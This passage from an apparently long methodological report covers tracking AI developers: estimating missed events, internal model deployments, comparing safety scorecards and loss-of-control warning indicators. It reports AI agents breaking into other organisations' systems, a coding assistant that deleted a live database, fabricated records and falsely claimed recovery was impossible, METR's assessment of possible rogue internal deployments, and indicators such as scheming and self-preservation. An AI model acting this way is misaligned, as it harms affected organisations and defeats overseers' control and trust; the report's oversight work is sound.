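Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their criteria, which cover whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Two scorers might both follow the rules correctly and give it the same mark.

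Aiming for high agreement can reduce validity, because it favours questions that are easy to answer. Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no indicators partly to reduce subjectivity, and acknowledge that these can leave out valuable information. In an event record, the assumed direction of risk will probably have the lowest agreement of any field, but it is also the field closest to the record's purpose. Dropping it would raise average agreement but make the record less useful. The owner should instead publish this field's alpha separately and, if it is low, show both coders' answers and reasons.

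Low agreement still limits what anyone can conclude from a field. If coders agree on the direction of risk no more often than they would by chance, their entries can't be a useful measure of it. Even if coders agree often, showing that the entries are useful takes evidence from outside the coding, such as whether events marked "up" come before harm more often than events marked "down".

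## Estimating which events are missing

Two coders can agree on every entry and still both miss the same event. Events can be missing from a record in three ways:

- **Missed public events:** the information was available, but no coder found it.
- **Undisclosed events:** the developer told no outsider, so no search could have found them.
- **Late entries:** the event is in the record, but a coder entered it too late for anyone to act on it.

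A monitor can compare two public lists to estimate how many public events are missing from them. This comparison gives no information about undisclosed events, for which the monitor needs evidence from inside the companies.

### Public events that the record missed

Coverage is the share of the events within the codebook's scope that the record contains. Nobody knows the total number of events, but capture–recapture can estimate it from lists of events. Biologists use this method to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If 80% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 80% of the fish in the lake.

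Suppose tracker A lists 60 events, tracker B lists 50, and 40 events appear on both lists. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Tracker A has 40 of tracker B's 50 events, or 80%. If A also has 80% of all events, its 60 events imply a total of 75:

estimated total = (events in A × events in B) / events in both = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

The two trackers found 70 different events between them, and there are an estimated five more that neither found. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the usual 95% interval for the total runs from the 70 events already found to about 81.

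The most doubtful assumption is that the trackers find events independently. If both read only the companies' own blogs, the calculation estimates only the number of events on those blogs, because an event announced anywhere else cannot appear on either list. If another 25 events appear only in court filings, procurement notices and local newspapers, the estimate leaves them out and both trackers look much more complete than they are.

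| | Estimate from the two lists | True figure in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Total events | 75 | 100 |
| Coverage of tracker A | 80% | 60% |
| Coverage of A and B together | 93% | 70% |

The estimate is also too low, though usually by less, if both trackers read widely but notice mainly famous events. Both will record the launch of a flagship model, but both can easily miss a reworded footnote in a safety framework. Their large overlap on famous events then makes them seem more thorough than they are.

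Other problems make the estimate too high. If the coders fail to match four of the 40 shared events because the trackers dated or described them differently, the estimate rises from 75 to 83. The estimate also rises if the trackers specialise, because a list made up mostly of releases and a list made up mostly of contracts would share few events, however complete each was.

In *No News Is Good News* (2015), the political scientists Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan applied the method to their database of protests, riots and other unrest in Africa, treating reports from the news agencies Associated Press and Agence France-Presse as the two lists. These lists aren't independent either, since both agencies are likely to have reporters in the capital and few in remote areas. The problem is probably worse with news about AI developers, because so much of it starts with a company announcement.

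No two of the existing trackers cover the same kinds of events, so the record's owner would have to commission a second list. This list can be short, but it should come from different sources, such as filings, government notices and the local press. If tracker A had 60 events and the second list had 20, of which 12 were also in tracker A, the estimated total would be 60 × 20 / 12 = 100. If there are enough events, the owner should also make separate estimates for releases, agreements and framework changes, because a combined estimate can hide poor coverage of agreements when most releases are recorded.

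### Models that stay inside the company

Capture–recapture can't count events that a developer keeps secret, because they don't appear on any public list. Internal deployment is the most important case. As Brundage and colleagues point out, a model can cause harm even if its developer never offers it to outsiders, yet most outside assessments rely on public information and public products.

Four sources from 2026 give some idea of what a public record leaves out.

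| Source | What it could observe | Who supplied the data |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | The most capable internal models of four companies, 16 February to 16 March, and how staff used and monitored them | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, plus METR's own tests |
| Anthropic's measurements of its own pace | AI's share of research work, numbers of agents and blocked actions, mostly for August | Anthropic |
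| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Test scores of unreleased models, computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, 12 August to 29 October | Anthropic |
| *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* | Published statements about how much research AI agents do and who checks it | The companies, through their public disclosures |

**METR's Frontier Risk Report** was the broadest study. The companies let METR use their internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but did not think they could have made it hard to stop. METR designed the exercise around companies instead of releases, so it could study a model with no release date.

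Each company could leave the pilot without public notice until it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusion.

On 17 September, Anthropic published figures on how much of the company's research and development AI had taken over. On its scale, AI "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the earlier figure at less than 1% in February, while Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. The difference hardly affects the trend, but a coder should check the dates against Anthropic's post.

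About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. An event record can't list these blocked decisions individually because Anthropic published only overall figures. Some may have been false alarms.

Anthropic built its measure of AI-led work from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate work done by AI could distort the results.

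In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty, and considered informal staff polls claiming a twelvefold productivity gain very weak evidence.

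METR accepts no payment for this work, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that AI companies give it access to models and free usage, some of which it uses for its own research. Anthropic withheld some data it considered too sensitive and later redacted other evidence. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

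In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of research, review and decisions from staff to AI agents. They work at Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, but they based this study on public documents. From Anthropic's figures, they calculate that its agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on the main platform, of which people review about 50, or at most one in a million.

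Their attempt to compare companies shows how little the public figures have in common. Anthropic publishes the share of work at each level of automation. OpenAI publishes how often its agents succeed at different kinds of task, and how many days of agent work it uses for each day of human work (5.7 in November). Pistillo and colleagues say such disclosures are voluntary and sporadic, and that each company uses its own measures. They recommend that the US government set a common standard and that independent assessors, of which Apollo is one, check the results.

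### What a count of releases leaves out

METR's assessment lists four unreleased Anthropic models, one from 2022 and three from 2026. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. A monitor that counted only releases would have missed these models, even though it would have recorded several Anthropic launches in those months.

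The missing models change how capable the company's AI appears. Anthropic combines the results of many tests into a single index. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, gives Model 4 a score of 178.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, a public model, 174.5. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates 1.5 points on the index with about a month of progress. If the scores and this conversion are right, the release record was nearly three months behind the company's best model. A coder should check the scores against METR's page before entering them.

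An index of general ability can also understate the gap. According to thezvi, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of the released model on the index, but it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic may have built Model 2 specifically for internal research, which is the use outside observers are least likely to see.

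The evidence that releases also hide the rate of progress is weaker. Anthropic estimated in a system card, using public models, that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR added unreleased models and got 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two estimates are compatible. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the added models matter because they rule out an explanation the public models left open, namely that capability jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

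The record should give each known internal model its own thread, with a date range for the end of training and the date outsiders first learned of the model. For instance, if METR's publication was the first disclosure of Model 3, outsiders learned of it between 36 and 96 days after training ended. When nothing is known about a developer's internal models, the entry should read "no release observed" rather than "no new model", because the coder can't rule out an unreleased one.

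Some of these gaps would become visible if developers announced the expected start and end of each large training run, as Belfield proposes. Coders could then ask why a run had ended without a release. Pistillo and colleagues propose another useful disclosure, a list of the decisions that a company reserves for people, such as approving a large training run or an internal deployment. Coders could track changes to that list as they track changes to a safety framework.

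### Events entered too late

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its Winter 2025 AI Safety Index on 8 November 2025 and published the index in December. It notes that four models came out too late to be included: Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four appeared within 16 days of the cut-off, so by publication at least half of the eight companies had a newer model than the index covered.

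A cut-off is reasonable for a scorecard, because reviewers need the same evidence for every company. The note also makes this cut-off easy to allow for. But someone who cites "the December 2025 index" may assume the evidence runs to December.

Findings from studies with inside access can be even older at publication. METR's Frontier Risk Report came out on 19 May, 64 days after its assessment period ended, and METR expected agents' ability to sustain a rogue deployment to grow substantially in the months after that period. In September, Anthropic reported that about 6% of research computing power went to safety work, based on one week in July. A coder should enter such findings under the period they describe, not the month of publication.

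In a running event record, recent months nearly always look quieter than they were, because developers disclose some events late, as they did with several incidents in 2026, and the monitor takes time to record them. The monitor can estimate how many events are missing from past delays, as insurers do for accidents that nobody has reported yet. Suppose coders have typically entered 80% of a month's eventual total by the end of that month. If the record has 12 events for October on 31 October, the eventual total should be about 12 / 0.8 = 15. This works only if delays stay roughly the same, and it can't count events that nobody ever discloses.

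A tracker that stops updating can also make it look as if events have stopped. AI Lab Watch has been unmaintained since September 2025, so a chart based on its updates would fall to zero that autumn, even though developers were still releasing models every few weeks. Anyone who uses it in a record should mark the months from October 2025 as "not observed" for that source.

When a source is lost, its replacement may record more or fewer events, so coders should apply the new source to a few months that the old one also covered. If it records 13 events where the old one recorded ten, a 30% rise in the series at the changeover may come only from the change of source. AI Lab Watch had already stopped, so coders have to apply its replacement to earlier months, going back into the summer of 2025.

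### Chinese developers and other gaps in language

An English-language record can miss safety commitments by Chinese developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, and both got an F for safety frameworks in the Winter 2025 index. But in December 2024 they were among 17 Chinese companies that signed AI safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance, including a commitment to test models for severe threats. The pledge was voluntary and is not evidence of what the companies did afterwards, but a record that omitted it would wrongly show them as having promised nothing.

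Some events are missing because countries regulate AI differently. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that Chinese rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents are stricter on some points than those Western companies face. A company that follows such rules may never describe its practices in a published framework, where most Western trackers look. Surveys can fill this gap only if companies answer them. Four of the five American companies in the Institute's index replied to its questions, but only one of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, did.

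China's internet regulator publishes lists of registered generative AI services, and companies generally have to register a service before offering it to the public. This registry makes a good second list for capture–recapture because it doesn't depend on company blogs. Coders would have to match its entries carefully, since many registered services run on another company's model and the registration date isn't the release date.

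Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, fills part of the gap. It publishes reports and a newsletter in English on Chinese policy, research and industry commitments, and in late 2025 it launched a platform that tests released models from Chinese and foreign developers for dangerous capabilities. These sources don't provide a full list of releases, contracts and policy changes. An organisation in its position also needs good relations with Chinese companies and officials, which could make it slow to publish embarrassing news. METR has admitted to a similar pressure in its dealings with American companies.

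To measure how much Concordia AI adds, the record's owner can have a coder who reads Chinese search company websites, company accounts on the messaging service WeChat and government notices for one month, without consulting Concordia AI. If the coder finds 20 events, of which the English sources have eight and Concordia AI has another five, adding Concordia AI would raise coverage of that list from 40% to 65%. The owner could use the seven remaining events to decide which Chinese sources to add. But once the record includes entries from Concordia AI, the owner can no longer use Concordia AI's list as an independent check.

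No monitor based in China supplies the missing information on internal deployment. METR's pilot covered four American companies, Anthropic's figures cover only Anthropic, and the measurements in the Handoff paper come mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI. Chinese developers publish the weights of many models, so outsiders can examine those more closely than most American models, but published weights don't reveal what the companies run internally.

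English-language coverage of American companies can also be incomplete. The fullest account of OpenAI's interview about cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was in Greek. But foreign coverage needs the same checks as any other. 新智元 wrote that METR had found the pace of Anthropic's progress was completely out of control, which is far stronger than METR's estimate of a rough doubling.

### What the record should publish about itself

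A record should come with a coverage statement describing where it might be incomplete. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include the conditions under which they are valid and expire when those conditions no longer hold. An event record needs the same rule. The statement below uses the invented figures from this section, with tracker A as the record.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
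| Scope | Releases, agreements and framework changes by twelve named developers |
| Period | 1 July to 31 October 2026; last search on 31 October |
| Sources | Company pages and news in English, daily; Chinese company pages and government notices, monthly; nothing in Korean or French |
| Public events | 60 recorded; estimated coverage 60% to 80%, lower for agreements and for Chinese developers |
| Undisclosed events | No estimate; internal models appear only if a developer, an evaluator or a confirmed leak has revealed them |
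| Late entries | About 20% of a month's events arrive after the month ends, so October is incomplete |
| Breaks | None in this period; entries before October 2025 relied partly on AI Lab Watch |
| Valid until | 31 January 2027, or earlier if a source stops, the list of developers changes or the codebook gets a new main version |

The 80% estimate is the top of the range for public events because it came from two trackers that rely on the same blogs. The lower figure came from the short list drawn from other sources. There is no figure for undisclosed events because any number would be a guess, though a blank could be mistaken for zero.

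## Comparing one developer with another

AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% for safety and Meta 5%. SaferAI's study, by Stelling and colleagues, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta 21%. Google DeepMind therefore looks far ahead of Meta on the first scorecard and about level with it on the second.

Both scores for Meta can be right because they measure different things. SaferAI scored only what each company's safety framework commits it to do. Meta's framework describes scenarios in which a model could cause a catastrophe, such as breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help. It also has more detailed commitments on monitoring models after release than Google DeepMind's framework, which leaves more to the company's discretion. For example, Google DeepMind's framework states that safety arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary", and SaferAI gives fewer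 points for "may" than for "will".

AI Lab Watch covered much more than frameworks. Stein-Perlman (2025) collected actions that companies could take to improve safety and public information on what they were doing. In one category, he scored companies on whether they were planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and that safety is difficult. Google DeepMind got 26%, the highest of seven companies, and Meta got 0%. He had doubts about the figures but defended them in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* as much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

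SaferAI's scores are therefore the better guide to what a company has promised. AI Lab Watch's scores come closer to measuring what it does, but they are more than a year old.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them (including deciding how much risk is acceptable), treating them with safeguards, and governance (who decides and who checks). Within each dimension, some criteria carry more weight than others.

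| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
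| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice of all twelve | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The criteria describe an ideal, so a median of 18% doesn't mean the typical company does 18% of what safety requires. The last row, which is easier to interpret, combines the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and comes to 54%. A company could therefore score three times the median by adopting commitments its peers have already published.

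Another version of the study puts this ceiling at 51%. The current figure, from the March 2026 revision, is 54%, which matches the average of the four ceilings in the table. One sentence in the revision still gives 28% as the ceiling for risk analysis, though its tables give 39%. Using 28% would make the overall ceiling 51%, so the other version probably used it.

Nearly all the frameworks share some gaps. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. Companies did better on describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50%.

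G42's third place needs a caveat because SaferAI helped write its framework. A framework will tend to fit the criteria if the same organisation worked on both, even if nobody scored it generously. G42 came second on governance, partly because it was the only company with a dedicated management committee for risk and because it promised annual external audits. Leaving G42 out doesn't change the median, but it would lower the top score on several criteria.

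A developer can also score highly and still behave poorly. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for its commitments to disclose risk assessments, the joint highest score, yet xAI launched Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can overrate companies that promise much but do little, and underrate companies that haven't written down their good practices. They also suggest that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them.

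### The AI Safety Index, Summer 2026

The AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their promises. Its six domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The evidence includes benchmark results, lobbying and the treatment of whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute also sent companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The seven reviewers graded each domain against absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A.

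The table shows the average scores on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 and winter 2025 reports.

| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest grade | Place, winter to summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | 1 to 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | 2 to 2 |
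| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | 3 to 3 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | 6 to 4 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | 5 to 5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | 8 to 6 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | 4 to 7 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | 7 to 8 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 | F | New, 9 |

Existential safety was the weakest domain, with no developer graded above D+. Anthropic had the highest grade in five domains, while OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and used more varied outside testers.

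Axios and the Institute both described the changes since winter by rank. Meta also rose and xAI also fell by score, but ranks can be misleading. In the winter edition, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth. Since then, DeepSeek has lost 0.55 points, slightly more than xAI's 0.52, but has dropped only one place. Alibaba Cloud has lost 0.11 points but risen two places. Letter grades can mislead too, since OpenAI went from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points.

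Meta gained 0.22 points, enough to move it from sixth to fourth even if no other score had changed. Its grades rose in four domains but fell from D+ to D- in current harms, possibly because the Institute had added two indicators to that domain, on major safety incidents and military use. These additions explain little of xAI's fall, because xAI already had an F in that domain. xAI's biggest losses were in governance, from D to F, and in information sharing, from C to D.

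The survey may explain part of both moves. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies had answered it for the winter edition. Five also answered for the summer edition, including Meta but not xAI. Whether they were the same five matters for comparing the editions, because answering the survey is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If xAI answered in winter and Meta didn't, some of the change in their scores would reflect whether they answered the survey rather than how they build or test models.

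DeepSeek's score nearly tripled between the first two editions in the table, then fell by more than half. A change in reviewers, their weights or the evidence seems at least as likely an explanation as safety practices changing that much in both directions within a year. The Institute could narrow down the cause by having the current panel regrade a few files from the previous edition without knowing the old grades.

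### What the Transparency Index shows about change over time

A comparison over time needs the same questions, companies and way of gathering evidence. All three have changed in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues report average scores out of 100 of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025, and conclude that the progress of 2024 has been reversed.

The fall is partly due to a change in which companies the index scored. The 2025 edition added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored below the average. Based on the published group averages, the 2025 average would have been about 45 without these three, so they account for roughly five of the 17 points lost. Companies that left the index may account for more.

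Comparing only companies present in both years removes this problem. Wan and colleagues list six such companies whose scores fell: Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The average loss of 15.5 points is consistent with the overall fall, but Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points lost, and the other four lost an average of less than seven. The list also omits at least two companies that were in both editions, AI21 Labs and Writer, which had some of the highest scores in 2025, so the average change across all companies present in both years could be quite different.

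Even if every edition had covered the same companies, the questions would still have changed. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, but the team substantially revised them for 2025, for example by adding more on how companies acquire data. A loss of five points could mean that Anthropic disclosed less, or that it disclosed the same amount and the new questions were harder.

The method of gathering evidence also changed. In 2024, all 14 companies submitted reports on their own practices. In 2025, six of the 13 did not, including Anthropic and Mistral, so the team searched for the information itself. A company that writes its own report can answer every question directly and may publish new information in the process. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, so the index helped cause that year's increase in transparency.

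The safest conclusion is that Meta and Mistral became markedly less transparent as the index measures it, and that the direction for Amazon, Anthropic and Google is uncertain. OpenAI's 14-point loss is weaker evidence of a decline than the losses at Meta and Mistral, but stronger than the changes at the other three. The team could make the comparison more reliable by scoring the 2024 documents with the 2025 indicators, or by publishing each company's results on only the indicators that stayed the same.

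A single disclosure can be better evidence of change than the total score. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of training its model in 2024 but not in 2025. A change in scoring can't explain that difference, and it belongs in an event record as a withdrawn disclosure.

Comparisons within the 2025 edition are sounder, since every company was assessed on the same questions. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. But IBM is not among the twelve companies whose safety frameworks SaferAI scored. A company can be very open about its data and computing power without promising much about catastrophic risk.

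### Why two rankings can agree without measuring risk

Two studies may rank companies in a similar order without having identified the safer ones. SaferAI's study and the White House commitments study by Wang and colleagues cover eight of the same companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar the two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

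Calculating it involves ranking the eight companies in each study and squaring the difference (d) between each company's two ranks. Companies with equal scores share the average of their places, so two companies tied for fifth both get 5.5.

| Company | Rank in SaferAI's study | Rank in the White House study | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 3 | 5.5 | 6.25 |
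| Google | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 5.5 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Amazon | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

Nvidia and Cohere take the last two places in both studies and add almost nothing to the disagreement. The squared differences therefore add up to about 11.5, and with n = 8 companies the simple formula gives:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 11.5 / (8 × 63) = 0.86

This correlation is high but based on very few companies, so a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to almost 1. Most of the disagreement is in the middle of the table, and Meta alone contributes more than half of the sum. Meta and Google DeepMind are one percentage point apart in SaferAI's study, and if they swapped places, the correlation would rise to 0.92.

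The two studies could agree for reasons that have little to do with risk. Both score companies on what they have published, and a large company with many policy staff can publish more. A ranking by policy team size might correlate with each study as well as the studies correlate with each other. The studies also cover some of the same topics, such as outside testing and the security of model weights, so a company that wrote one good document could score well in both.

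Someone would have to compare a score with outcomes to show that it measures risk. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in both studies, yet AI agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. A high ranking therefore doesn't mean that a developer will avoid serious incidents. These incidents don't show that a high score makes harm more likely, because both companies run very capable agents on a large scale, which gives them more opportunities for an accident, and both disclosed what had happened.

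None of these scores accounts for how dangerous a company's models are. Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index, but a company with weak safeguards and a modest model may pose less risk of catastrophe than one with better safeguards and a model that can break into well-defended networks. A ranking of safety practices can help show which companies could do more. Ranking companies by risk would also require evidence on capabilities, internal use and security, much of which isn't public.

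### Rules for a fair comparison

Comparisons between developers should use evidence from the same date. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34% for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, while the summer 2026 Safety Index used evidence up to June. Comparing the 34% with a score for a competitor's current framework would be unfair to one of the developers. If the dates can't match, the comparison should state both.

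As in checks on commitments, "not applicable" and missing evidence must be recorded separately from zero. SaferAI's study gave xAI zero for security measures because xAI's framework mentions only "appropriate information security standards". That score is fair for the text, but it doesn't show that xAI's model weights are unprotected.

The codebook should also define which entities count as part of each company. The White House study scores Google, while SaferAI and the Safety Index assess Google DeepMind. The Safety Index grades Alibaba Cloud, and the Transparency Index scores Alibaba. Anyone combining these sources has to decide whether a parent's promise binds its subsidiary and whether an incident at one counts against the other. Either answer can be reasonable if the same rule applies to every company, but it would be unreasonable to count Google's promises for Google DeepMind and leave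 out Google's failures.

Counts should be adjusted for the number of models each developer releases. Suppose Developer A releases twelve models in a year and publishes three system cards late, while Developer B releases two and publishes one late. Developer A has more late cards, but its rate is 25% and Developer B's is 50%. With only two releases, one late card could easily be a one-off, so the comparison should show both rates and counts. Incident counts would be better adjusted for usage, but few companies publish comparable usage figures.

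Anyone publishing a ranking should first check how much other weights would change it. SaferAI gives each of its four dimensions a weight of 25%. If risk treatment counted for more than about 32%, with the other three sharing the rest equally, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta. OpenAI would overtake Anthropic if governance counted for less than about 19%. Neither alternative is unreasonable, so each pair would be better described as level. OpenAI scores higher than nine of the other eleven companies in every dimension, so no weighting of the dimensions could put any of those nine ahead of it.

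Where possible, it is better to compare a developer with its own past than with other developers, because differences in size, language and publishing habits matter less and an observer can see exactly what changed between two texts. In February 2025, for example, xAI committed in its draft framework to outside testing of its safeguards. By August, it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, but the next version referred to an "appropriate governance function". An observer can record both changes as a loss of detail or commitment without deciding which company is safer.

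A developer's safety score can stay the same while the risk from its models rises. Anthropic scored 2.67 in the winter 2025 Safety Index and 2.66 in summer 2026. In between, its Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working programs to exploit them without human guidance. If a developer's safeguards stay the same while its models improve this much, the risk has probably gone up. A record of safety scores should therefore show the developer's capability results for the same period beside them.

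## Deciding when to raise a warning, and testing the method on 2026

Even with a well-kept event record, someone must decide which entries justify an alarm. Analysts can list danger signs in advance and watch for them, or forecasters can follow the news and judge how likely a disaster has become. In 2026 it emerged that AI agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had broken into other organisations' systems, so analysts can check whether public events gave any warning.

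### Listing the signs in advance

American intelligence agencies developed the method of indications and warning after the Second World War to anticipate threats such as missile launches and troop deployments. Analysts name the threat, list what an adversary would do to prepare for it, and look for evidence of those preparations. They also agree beforehand how to respond, so that nobody has to design a response during a crisis.

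In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) applied the method to situations in which an AI system exceeds its limits and its operators can no longer prevent, contain or undo the results. They wrote the paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, after four closed meetings with company staff, researchers and policy experts. The first two columns of the table below summarise their seven indicators, and the third lists places where an outside observer might find evidence.

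| Indicator | Behaviour of the AI system | Where outsiders might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues other aims while appearing to follow instructions | System cards; outside evaluators' reports |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users, or gets people to give it more access | Complaints and lawsuits; seldom company announcements |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by misstating or leaving out facts | System cards; reasons for cancelling a release |
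| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | System cards; outside evaluators' reports |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions or data beyond its limits | Incident reports by the developer or the victim |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursues a goal that looked right in training but is wrong elsewhere | Analyses published after an incident |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its safe behaviour | Successive system cards, if the tests stay the same |

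None of the seven is a release, a partnership or a change in a commitment, so an event record can capture them only through the documents that accompany such events or through incident reports. For example, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest checking for unauthorised resource acquisition by looking for unexpected network connections and unusual permission requests, which normally only the developer or the victim can see. The comparison with military intelligence is weak here because an army preparing to attack has to move troops and fuel, whereas an AI agent can leave a test environment without its developer first doing anything unusual in public.

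The paper also proposes six warning levels. At Level 0 nobody has observed any of the behaviours, and at Level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5 controls have failed and large-scale harm is occurring.

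Two coders could easily assign different levels to the same case. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the data could not be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. Those three indicators, together with the concealment and harm, suggest Level 4, but the incident was isolated, which suggests Level 2. The scale doesn't specify whether a case must meet all the Level 4 conditions or only some. Many of the 2026 break-ins are also hard to classify, because they began in controlled tests (Level 1) but affected real organisations (Level 2 or above).

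The authors decline to say which level applied when they wrote. A level summarises indications but has no time window or probability, so it isn't a prediction. The levels are still an attempt to fill a gap identified in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which had found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response.

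### Asking forecasters

Sentinel, whose forecasters gave the 14% chance of a cyberattack costing more than $15 billion, starts with the news instead of a list of signs. Its software collects millions of news items a week, language models pick out the ones that seem most important, and forecasters examine these and estimate the probabilities of possible disasters. The organisation had five part-time forecasters in November 2025, according to *Sentinel* (rai and NunoSempere, 2025).

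Sentinel reports a Brier score of 0.1777. This score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 14% forecast scores 0.02 if the event doesn't happen and 0.74 if it does. Lower is better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

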